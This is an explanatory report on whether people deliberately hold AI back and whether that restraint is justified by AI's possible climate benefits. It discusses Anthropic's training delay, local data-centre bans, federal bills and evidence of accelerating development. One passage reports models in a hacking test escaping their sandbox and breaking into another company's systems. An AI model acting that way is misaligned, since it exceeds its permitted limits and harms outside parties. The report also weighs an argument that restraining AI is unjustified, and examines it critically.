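# Whether Humans Deliberately Hold AI Back, and Whether That Is Justified If AI Could Help Save the Earth

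## The question and the argument behind it

Some people suspect that humans hold artificial intelligence (AI) back to protect themselves, and ask whether that is justified if a more capable AI could help save the planet. AI means computer systems that do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing software, predicting the shape of a protein or forecasting a flood. People who hope AI will help with climate change can still disagree about how fast it should advance. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, told the journalist Ezra Klein that people who want to turn a corner on climate change should "lean into AI". Noah Gordon quotes the remark in Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026) and doubts it. Around the same time Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", which means slowing the growth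 of AI's abilities without stopping it. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amodei also hopes AI will solve the climate crisis, and that he presents the slower pace as a way of getting there safely.

### Three questions in one

The everyday question runs together a question of fact, a question of motive and a question of justification.

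The factual question is whether anyone deliberately limits AI. In this report, restraint means a limit on AI's capability, speed, release, use or independence that someone chose and that changes what would otherwise have happened. A shortage of chips may slow AI as much as any law does, but it isn't restraint, because nobody chose it as a limit. A law against something that no company intended to do isn't restraint either, because it has no effect.

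People's motives for limiting AI may include fear for their lives, jobs or market share, or concern for others. Whether a limit is justified is a separate question, which depends on everything the limit protects and everything lost because of it.

Whether a government is holding AI back, why it does so and whether the delay is justified are separate questions, as an invented case shows. A government orders an AI company to withhold a finished system for six months while outside testers examine it. The minister behind the order mainly wants to give a domestic rival time to catch up. The testers then discover that the system gives working instructions for making a dangerous virus, and the company repairs it. The order did hold the system back, and there was good reason for the delay despite the minister's shabby motive. If a minister who cared only about the public ordered the same delay for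 tests that nobody had reason to think would find anything, while a drought-relief programme waited for the system, the motive would be blameless but the order would look wrong. If the company had not planned to release the system for another eight months anyway, the order would not have held it back, whatever the minister's motive.

The same care applies to people who want AI to go faster. Huang's company sells the chips that AI runs on, so he gains if the world embraces AI. That is a reason to check his claim, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. Gordon, a critic, concedes that AI's boosters "are not necessarily dishonest" and that their subject is inherently uncertain.

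### The AI in question

Much of the dispute depends on which kind of AI people have in mind. Narrow AI is built for one kind of task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives self-driving cars as an example, and a program that only forecasts floods is another. General-purpose AI can perform a wide range of tasks, or people can adapt it to do so. It includes the systems that chat, write programs and interpret images.

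Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, though definitions differ on whether specialised models count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term for particularly capable general-purpose AI, while *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also includes models at the forefront of a specialised domain, so the world's best weather model might count under the second definition but not the first. Lawmakers have preferred a numerical threshold. A 2025 California statute, Senate Bill 53, sets it at models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains. A fixed threshold is easy to check but goes out of date, because a model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next.

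A limit on frontier AI need not apply to a flood-forecasting system. Someone who objects to restraint on climate grounds therefore has to say which systems would help and whether the limits apply to them.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims it is meant to pursue. Human control is people's ability to inspect, correct, stop or replace a system. An incident from July 2026 involves both. The AI company OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must break into deliberately flawed software inside a sealed practice environment. When some tasks seemed impossible, the models kept trying, found flaws in real software outside the environment, and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Hattiangadi and colleagues object to press reports that the models had "gone rogue", because they think such systems have no human-like intentions. They hold OpenAI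 fully responsible, since it had removed many safeguards and left the models running for weeks with too little supervision. On their account, the models did the task in a way that their designers did not intend. That is a failure of alignment, and the thin supervision was a failure of control.

Alignment and control can exist without each other. People can keep a badly aligned system harmless if they watch it closely and can switch it off. A well-aligned system might do no damage even if nobody could stop it, but people would then be relying on having got the alignment right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves "loss of control" for cases in which systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

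### What "saving the Earth" can mean

People who talk of saving the Earth may mean keeping the climate stable, preserving species and ecosystems, or protecting humanity from a global catastrophe, whether from warming, a pandemic, a war or AI itself. The physical planet is in no danger from anything humans or their machines are likely to do.

These aims overlap a good deal, but an action can serve one and neglect another. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, believes AI could improve the science of cooling the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If the spraying worked, it would lower temperatures but would not remove carbon dioxide from the air, so the sea would keep absorbing the gas and becoming more acidic, which damages coral and shellfish. Both sides appeal to the aim of avoiding catastrophe. Hattiangadi and colleagues call climate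 change an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Many who want restraint say the same of AI. If saving the Earth means avoiding such a catastrophe, it could be a reason for restraint as easily as a reason against it.

In 2009 Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed nine planetary boundaries, now a widely used yardstick for the climate and living nature. The boundaries are limits on human pressure on the Earth beyond which the risk of large, abrupt or irreversible damage rises. Their reference point is the Holocene, the roughly 11,700 years of fairly steady climate in which people developed farming and cities. *Planetary Health Check 2026* (Caesar, Rockström and colleagues, 2026), the yearly assessment from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), finds that humanity has crossed seven of the nine. The table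 combines the descriptions in PIK's *A Rough Guide to Planetary Boundaries* with the assessment's risk levels, as reported in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026).

| Boundary | What scientists measure | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Greenhouse gases in the atmosphere | Crossed, high risk |
| Biosphere integrity | Decline of biodiversity and of working ecosystems | Crossed, high risk |
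| Biogeochemical flows | Disruption of nitrogen and phosphorus cycles by fertiliser and livestock waste | Crossed, high risk |
| Novel entities | Release of untested man-made substances that the Earth cannot safely absorb | Crossed, high risk |
| Land-system change | Conversion of natural land, especially forest, to farms, cities and infrastructure | Crossed, increasing risk |
| Freshwater change | Departure from normal water levels in rivers, lakes, groundwater and soil | Crossed, increasing risk |
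| Ocean acidification | Acidity from the carbon dioxide that the sea absorbs | Crossed, increasing risk |
| Atmospheric aerosols | Concentration of tiny particles in the air | Safe globally, but not in some regions such as South Asia |
| Stratospheric ozone | Thinning of the ozone layer | Safe, though recovery has slowed |

Older texts may count only six breached boundaries, because the seventh, ocean acidification, was added in 2025 (PIK, *Seven of nine planetary boundaries now breached*, 2025). According to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026), all seven are now at their highest recorded levels, and only ozone and aerosols have improved over the past decade.

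The count is a coarse measure. A boundary marks where risk starts to rise, so crossing one does not necessarily mean sudden collapse. Each edition also uses its own definitions, and Globaia's *Planetary Boundaries*, an interactive display made with PIK's support, warns that a reading can change because the science has changed, even if the planet has not. In November 2026, Su, Rockström and colleagues proposed limits for the world's ice, snow and frozen ground, which may eventually become a tenth boundary. They judge that the frozen world has already left its safe range or is bound to leave it.

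### The rescue argument

The case against restraint usually reaches the public in pieces. Huang supplies the hope and the exhortation. The investor Andrew Beebe supplies a judgement of the balance in Heatmap's *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026), while granting that AI has a heavy carbon cost. Others add the charge of selfishness. Put together and stated in full, the pieces make what can be called the rescue argument:

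1. The Earth's living systems face grave harm that human institutions are failing to prevent.
2. More capable AI would prevent much of that harm.
3. Restraint stops or delays that help.
4. The reasons for restraint are human self-interest, and they do not outweigh the loss.

Therefore restraint is unjustified.

Hardly anyone quoted in the debate accepts the whole argument. Even Huang, one of the most prominent advocates of going faster, supports some restraint. Dina (2026) reports in *'Don't ship the product'* that Huang, in the same interview, said AI companies that cannot control their models should not release them, and also supported auditors.

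People can test each premise separately. Premise 1, on grave harm and failing institutions, rests partly on the boundaries and partly on the record of governments. In its yearly comparison of climate promises with climate needs, published in October 2026, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) regards a breach of the Paris climate agreement's 1.5°C limit as unavoidable. On the best course left, warming would peak at about 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and then fall. That course requires the world to cut emissions by 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's summary, *UNEP* (2026). Current national pledges would cut them by only 5 to 8% and 11 to 15%, even if governments kept every one. The pledges put the world on course for 2.6°C of warming this century, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Policies now in force could bring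 2.8°C by 2100, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

However, "failing" is a weaker word than "unable". Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and by 0.8% a year since 2016, and UNEP sees "ample opportunity to accelerate action". Rockström says that people already have the knowledge and the solutions to change course. If so, people may lack the will to act, which directly affects whether AI could supply what is missing.

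Premise 2 reflects several hopes for AI. Demis Hassabis, who leads the AI company Google DeepMind, has wondered whether AI might deliver a perfect battery. Amodei hopes it will advance carbon removal, clean energy and lab-grown meat, and the investor Reid Hoffman hopes it will help with fusion power. A team led by the economist Nicholas Stern expects AI to improve weather forecasts, make wind and solar power more efficient and help alternative proteins compete. Several of these look like work for narrow AI, but others would need inventions that do not yet exist, and for those the premise depends on forecasts about frontier systems.

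Gordon objects that even a very good invention may not change political relations quickly enough. Hattiangadi and colleagues see no good reason to expect artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as a person in every area, before it is too late for the climate, and they add that the race to build it raises emissions in the meantime. They dispute the forecast of Alan Chan and colleagues, who expect AI systems to take over AI research entirely by 2028 and to improve very fast from then on. Someone who accepts that forecast will find premise 2 easier to believe, but would still need to explain how the new abilities would lower emissions and keep forests standing. If AI merely might prevent the harm, the weighing in premise 4 also has to reflect that uncertainty, since a small chance counts for less than a likely one.

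Premise 3, that restraint stops or delays the help, depends on what would have happened without the restraint. A pause, meaning a temporary halt to work on more capable AI, might delay an invention that only a more capable system could make, but it would leave existing forecasting tools running. Testing the premise requires tracing which useful work a particular limit delays and for how long. Restraint could also bring help sooner if it prevents an accident that would have turned the public against AI altogether.

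Premise 4 makes two claims about the reasons for restraint, one about their motive and one about their strength, and the conclusion needs only the second. Restraint may be right even if the reasons are selfish, provided they are very strong, as not wanting to die is, and it may be wrong if they are generous but trivial. The claim about motive can also be false on its own, because some people want limits for the Earth's own sake. *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence* (Gaffney, Luers et al., 2025), for example, proposes steering AI towards "planetary stability".

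Anyone who accepts all four premises, and the common moral view that it is wrong to block a great good for lesser reasons, has to accept the conclusion. If one premise is false, the argument fails, though restraint might still be wrong for other reasons, such as delaying medicines. More likely, a premise holds for some limits and some kinds of AI but not for others. For example, an argument against banning AI in flood forecasting may not apply to a ban on releasing untested frontier models.

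## Whether AI is deliberately held back

The third premise of the rescue argument, that restraint stops or delays AI's help, depends on there being some restraint. There was some in 2026, when Anthropic postponed training its next model and towns across the United States voted against data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. In the same months, outside researchers working inside Anthropic concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. Judging how much such limits held AI back therefore requires asking what companies would have done without them.

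### A test for restraint

AI is deliberately held back if someone chose to limit it and it would have gone further without that limit. The second condition is usually harder to check because it concerns something that didn't happen. Good evidence would be a company changing its existing schedule or withholding a finished product.

Motive is not part of the test, so people who block a data centre to save their drinking water may count as restraining AI even if they never thought about AI. Someone who complains that humans hold AI back usually means, more narrowly, that people do it on purpose to keep AI weak.

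A delay counts as deliberate restraint if a regulator refuses a grid connection when the equipment is available, but not if it results from a shortage of grid equipment or chips.

The US government deliberately holds AI back in China by restricting sales of advanced AI chips, which limits how much computing power Chinese companies can buy. Dario Amodei wants the restrictions to stay, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he lists "holding the line on export controls" as part of a plan for building AI more carefully. But these controls restrain AI in only one country. The chips that China cannot buy go to other customers, who may use them to build equally capable models, so the world's best AI may be no weaker as a result.

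Commercial delays are harder to classify. Suppose a company finishes training a model in March and releases it in June. The company held the model back if it could have sold it in March but waited for the results of safety tests, but not if the model was still too expensive to run. An outsider sees the same delay in both cases, and the company may have had both reasons. OpenAI has published measurements of an internal model that the public cannot use. This doesn't show that anyone is holding the model back, since OpenAI may not have finished it.

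Secrecy is also hard to classify. When METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, wrote up its study of Anthropic, the company removed details that it thought could "accelerate other AI developers". Its rivals would presumably move faster with those details. But Anthropic only declined to help its rivals, as nearly every company with a trade secret does. It put no limit on what they may do, so "restraint" is too strong a word.

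### Where the limits fall

People can limit how fast AI improves, who can use it, what it is used for, how much it does on its own, and the chips and land available for it. The table gives a current example of each limit.

| What the limit affects | Example | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Anthropic starts training its next model at least six weeks late | The company |
| Release | Anthropic pauses some model launches | The company |
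| Use | Safeguards stop models from helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons | Developers |
| Independence | Anthropic waits 14 days before a new frontier model helps to build its successors | The company |
| Access to chips | The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China | A national government |
| Access to sites | Monterey Park, California, bans data centres | Local voters |

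These limits differ greatly in reach. A safeguard against helping with biological weapons affects almost no users, and removing dangerous knowledge from a model during training also leaves almost all users unaffected for most purposes. Delaying the start of training affects everyone who would have used the finished model, but only for the length of the delay. The effect of a local ban depends on whether the developer can build in a neighboring town.

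Companies adopted most of the limits in the table voluntarily and can drop them just as freely.

### What Anthropic postponed

Anthropic is the clearest recent case of a leading company slowing itself down. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted the time mainly to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He said the delay was proactive and not a response to a security incident. It will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic may extend it.

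Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", given that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. However, the delay is narrow in scope. Rojas points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) that it does not affect the models Anthropic already offers. It also applies only to pretraining, and the rest of the company's research and development continues, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). A chemist using Anthropic's Claude to look for better battery materials in December lost nothing that month. Any loss would come later, if the next model arrives six weeks later than it otherwise would have.

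The delay easily meets the first condition of the test. The only evidence that it meets the second is Amodei's statement that pretraining would have begun in November. That is believable, but at most a month of the delay could have passed by the day of the announcement, and the rest was still a promise.

Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, some of them from the teams that make its models more capable. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the company has repaired more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems and built computing clusters with tightly restricted access. Only some of these measures hold AI back. Moving researchers off capability work probably slows that work, though Anthropic has given no estimate of how much. Securing the model's weights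 makes it harder to steal but doesn't reduce its capabilities.

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on the abilities of later models. The wait concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Amodei calls the wait experimental and a small first step, and wants the law to require a longer one.

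How much a two-week wait matters depends on how much research AI already does. In the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic added eight times as much code a day to the company's software as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that AI coding tools alone more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. The inference assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it was before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the modelling. Even if Kwa is right, Anthropic's staff can keep using the previous model during the wait, so they lose only the new model's advantage over it for two weeks.

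Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the same access as an employee. Their presence doesn't count as restraint under the test, because a company can be observed without slowing down. It would count if their findings led Anthropic to hold back a model. More immediately, evaluators with access to internal schedules could say whether a delay was real.

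None of this amounts to a pause. Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits and partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

### The votes against data centres

The most popular limits on AI in the United States are local. In April 2026 voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed an anti-data-centre referendum by about two to one. Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*, describes it as the first of its kind. In June voters in Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, voted 10,321 to 1,362 to ban all data centres from their city. The ban stays in force until voters reverse it.

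The movement spread much further on 3 November. CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states that would restrict construction, and voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026).

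Opponents of the projects spoke of utility bills, water use and air pollution. Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* lists similar arguments put to voters in Monterey Park, covering air quality, drinking water, public health, and electricity and water rates. These arguments come from campaigners and ballot papers, so they don't show what each voter thought. Some may have disliked AI itself, or the look of the buildings. But the public case was largely about the neighbourhood, and a good part of it was environmental, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that humans are protecting themselves at the Earth's expense.

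The votes restrain builders more clearly than they restrain AI. The Port Washington measure restricts future projects, but the city already had a large one under way. According to Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of American elections, that project is a planned $15 billion campus of four buildings on 670 acres, to be operated by OpenAI and the software company Oracle. It would need an estimated 3.5 gigawatts of electricity, more than three large nuclear reactors produce.

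Some measures restrict projects without banning them outright. One on the November ballot in Janesville, Wisconsin, would require voter approval for any project costing more than $450 million on undeveloped parts of a former industrial site. A company had proposed an $8 billion campus there.

A developer turned away from one town can try another, though this takes time and money. If that works, the vote changes where the developer builds but leaves AI about as capable as before. If enough towns refuse, the remaining sites become scarcer and more expensive, and the votes together hold AI back in a way no single vote could. No one has published an estimate of how much computing power the November measures will keep from being built. The measures meet the first condition of the test, but there isn't yet enough evidence to judge the second.

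### The bills in Congress

The US government has so far done little to hold frontier AI back at home. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes a federal government that worries about overregulation and has opposed attempts by the states to regulate frontier AI. Existing and emerging rules tend to require companies to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out how they will manage the risks. A framework restrains a company only if it contains a limit and the company keeps to that limit even when that puts it at a disadvantage.

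Attitudes in Congress have begun to change. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with colleagues from both parties. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents it as a national framework based on risk. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, said the July version would let officials suspend the development or deployment of a model. It would also have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, increasing federal control while reducing that of the states.

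*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three major proposals that existed by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so that provision of the July bill has been dropped.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
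- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

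None of the three is law, so none restrains anything yet. A company might slow down in anticipation of a law, but that would be its own choice, and showing that it had done so would take separate evidence. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act at once, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. For now, the federal approach is closer to encouraging AI companies to police themselves, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report the Trump administration has done in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, written for the Associated Press.

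### Evidence that development is speeding up

Anthropic, which postponed its next model, has also given outsiders the closest look so far at how fast a frontier developer is moving. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on "well-specified tasks", meaning work that a computer can grade.

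METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models rests mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of AI ability into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR's researchers would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

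They were confident that growth in computing power did not explain the change. They guessed that AI itself accounts for most of it, perhaps 80%, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. They also had access to the relevant information and found no bottleneck, such as a lack of chips or data, holding back Anthropic's progress. Shortages like these are often the first explanation people offer for why AI isn't moving faster.

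Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the researchers found most informative, but left them free to share their broadest conclusions. The measurement itself also has two problems. Progress on tasks that a computer can grade may not carry over to messier work. And when METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was 1.4 times, which may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low and made the later ones look better by comparison. The result also depends on which tasks the index contains. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's version has more coding and agent tasks than the original, which is published by the research group Epoch AI and relies more on advanced mathematics.

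The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) offers a simpler explanation of METR's findings in a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short posts. The comment argues that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If each company sped up once, Anthropic may just have reached the same stage later, and there is less need to suppose that AI has begun to accelerate its own development. This is a good objection to METR's account of the cause, but it casts little doubt on the speed-up itself, which nostalgebraist also finds in public data. The cause matters for future progress because a one-off gain leaves progress steady at a higher rate, while AI that improves AI research could keep raising the rate.

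A second line of evidence comes from OpenAI. In November 2026 it published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. The model reads the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the correct tokens received probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub>, the loss is

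L = −(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) / N

so a model that predicts better has a lower loss. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's loss to the resources spent on it, would have suggested a slowdown.

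The numbers look tiny because the scale is logarithmic. Suppose a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 50%. A year of progress would raise that to about 51% at the old rate and about 58% at the new rate, if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

This jump also has a fairly ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. When it solved the problem, around March 2026, it benefited from two years of accumulated research all at once. On this view, the steep line reflects a company catching up and may not last. The earlier slow stretch would also have been due to a technical failure rather than deliberate restraint.

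Loss is only a partial measure. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes that the text sample was small. Anthropic released its own curve on 4 December, and it also falls over time. When OpenAI published its figures, it proposed using loss to set limits. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss excellent for research but sees drawbacks in using it that way.

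Two other studies don't depend on either company's private data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well different curves predict results they were not fitted to. It reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures as early as April, and attributes this to reasoning models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested publicly available models for METR. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), they report that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Each piece of evidence has a different weakness, so it is unlikely that they all point the same way by accident.

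Investors are paying for faster AI development. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November, less than two weeks before Amodei announced the delay. Chan and Huamani said the offering could be the largest ever. The two Wisconsin campuses, one under way and one proposed, would cost a combined $23 billion. These sums don't measure how fast AI improves, but the investors clearly expect development to continue.

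### Weeks of delay against a doubled pace

A rough calculation compares the effects of Anthropic's restraint and its acceleration. At twice its old pace, the company makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in 104 weeks. Even if all progress stopped during the six-week delay, which likely overstates the delay's effect, the remaining 46 weeks would yield 92 weeks' worth of progress at the old pace. If Anthropic also trained four frontier models that year and stopped all work for 14 days after each, the figure would drop to 76. It would have to stop for half the year to cancel the doubling.

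The result is less lopsided if METR's estimate is too high. At 1.3 times the old pace, the same fourteen idle weeks would leave about 49 weeks' worth of progress, slightly less than Anthropic used to make in a year. But the company won't be idle in any of those weeks, because its other research continues during the delay and its older models keep helping during each wait. On any likely figures, Anthropic is moving faster with its restraint than it used to move without it.

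That is only one company, and it has announced more restraint than any other. Elsewhere in the United States, the legally binding limits mostly restrict where people may build, and nobody has measured their effects on AI. Export controls may well slow Chinese developers more than any of these limits slow American ones, but they are meant to determine who leads, and they don't restrict how fast American companies develop AI.

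People do deliberately hold AI back by choosing limits, some of which have effects. These limits are mostly narrow, such as moving a start date by weeks, requiring a two-week wait, refusing to help with weapons, or making a campus find another town. The claim that humanity as a whole is holding AI back doesn't fit the evidence from 2026. The companies closest to the frontier were speeding up with investors' money, and the federal powers that could have stopped them were still in draft.

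## Whose interests restraint serves

The limits on AI in 2026 were mostly narrow, but people can have selfish reasons for imposing even a narrow limit. The fourth premise of the rescue argument is that humans restrain AI out of self-interest. People who make this charge may mean that companies and states limit AI to gain an advantage over rivals, that living people limit it to protect their own lives, or that the human species limits it because it puts itself above other life. Each version is an accusation against different people and needs different evidence. For example, officials who don't fear AI at all can use an export control to seek power, and someone who fears that AI will kill them may care a great deal about forests.

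### Companies and states seeking an advantage

Regulatory capture happens when an industry comes to dominate the officials or lawmakers who are supposed to oversee it. The economist George Stigler, who formalised the theory in 1971, thought that industries usually acquire their own regulation and run it mainly for their own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, a few firms hold most of the resources and regulators know less than the firms do, all of which is true of AI.

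Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser in Washington, makes the accusation against Anthropic in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). In June 2026 Amodei had proposed mandatory tests for frontier models and a federal power to block those that fail. Miller replies that only rich companies could afford the tests, and that a ten-person start-up, unlike Anthropic, cannot hire people to follow complicated rules. He adds that the rules would suppress open models, which anyone can download and run, and push their users towards paid services like Anthropic's. He compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no cheap generic drug gets through.

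When the proposals appeared, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reports that one such critic, Anthropic investor Joe Lonsdale, warned that the safety rules favoured by Anthropic and OpenAI could create an oligopoly.

The accusation doesn't require anyone to lie. Economists have a theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", named after American campaigns to ban Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans out of conviction, and bootleggers welcomed them because they sold illegal liquor on Sundays. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. On this theory, sincere campaigners make the public argument while companies that stand to gain provide the influence.

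Amodei answers that Anthropic designs its proposals to slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. In an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker, he pointed out that California's Senate Bill 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. Anthropic also wants stricter tests for frontier models than for those behind them, and its preferred version of pacing would slow only the best models while others catch up.

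This answers the concern about the ten-person start-up, at least where a law contains such an exemption. It is less convincing about open models, because Amodei supports testing those too once they come close to the frontier, and a free model almost as good as Claude is probably the competitor Anthropic has most reason to fear. Miller's complaint about export controls on chips hardly supports his case that restraint shuts out rivals, since he argues that the controls spurred China to build a fierce rival to the American chip industry.

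Amodei has described the commercial effect of pacing in two ways. He told Baker that it "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs", but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Both could be true, because leading companies that slow down together keep their positions relative to each other but lose ground to the companies behind them. Whether pacing protects the leaders therefore depends on whether the rule also restricts those companies, which anyone can check once the rule is written.

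A company's requests to lawmakers are better evidence of its motives than its own account of them. A company that wanted strict rules as a barrier to competitors would presumably push for them when it had the chance. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, notes that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed the much weaker SB 53. Amodei says the company was ambivalent about SB 1047. Both accounts are partly right, because Anthropic opposed an early version of the bill but, after amendments, told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

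A draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices leaked to the press in October 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft did not include everything Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, still took the draft as a sign that the company would settle for too little.

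Critics therefore accuse the same company of wanting both overly strict and overly weak rules. An industry can capture regulation to make it stricter or weaker, but only strict rules would hold AI back, and the research so far is mostly about weak ones. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. The experts worried chiefly that capture would leave the United States with no AI regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals too much over others. Fifteen of the 17 interviews mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems lawmakers take up. Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, concedes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules and less often sought new barriers against competitors.

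Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for capture in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The most common justification, found in 16% of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation, which is an argument for less restraint. The count depends on a broad list of 27 mechanisms, which includes hyping a technology and complaining of unfair rules, and on a sample in which a quarter of the articles came from a collection that experts had put together with capture in mind. Two people read each article, and for 35 articles they had identified no mechanism in common before discussing their answers. The study shows which arguments companies and officials were reported to use, most of which favoured speed, but it isn't meant to measure how much capture there is.

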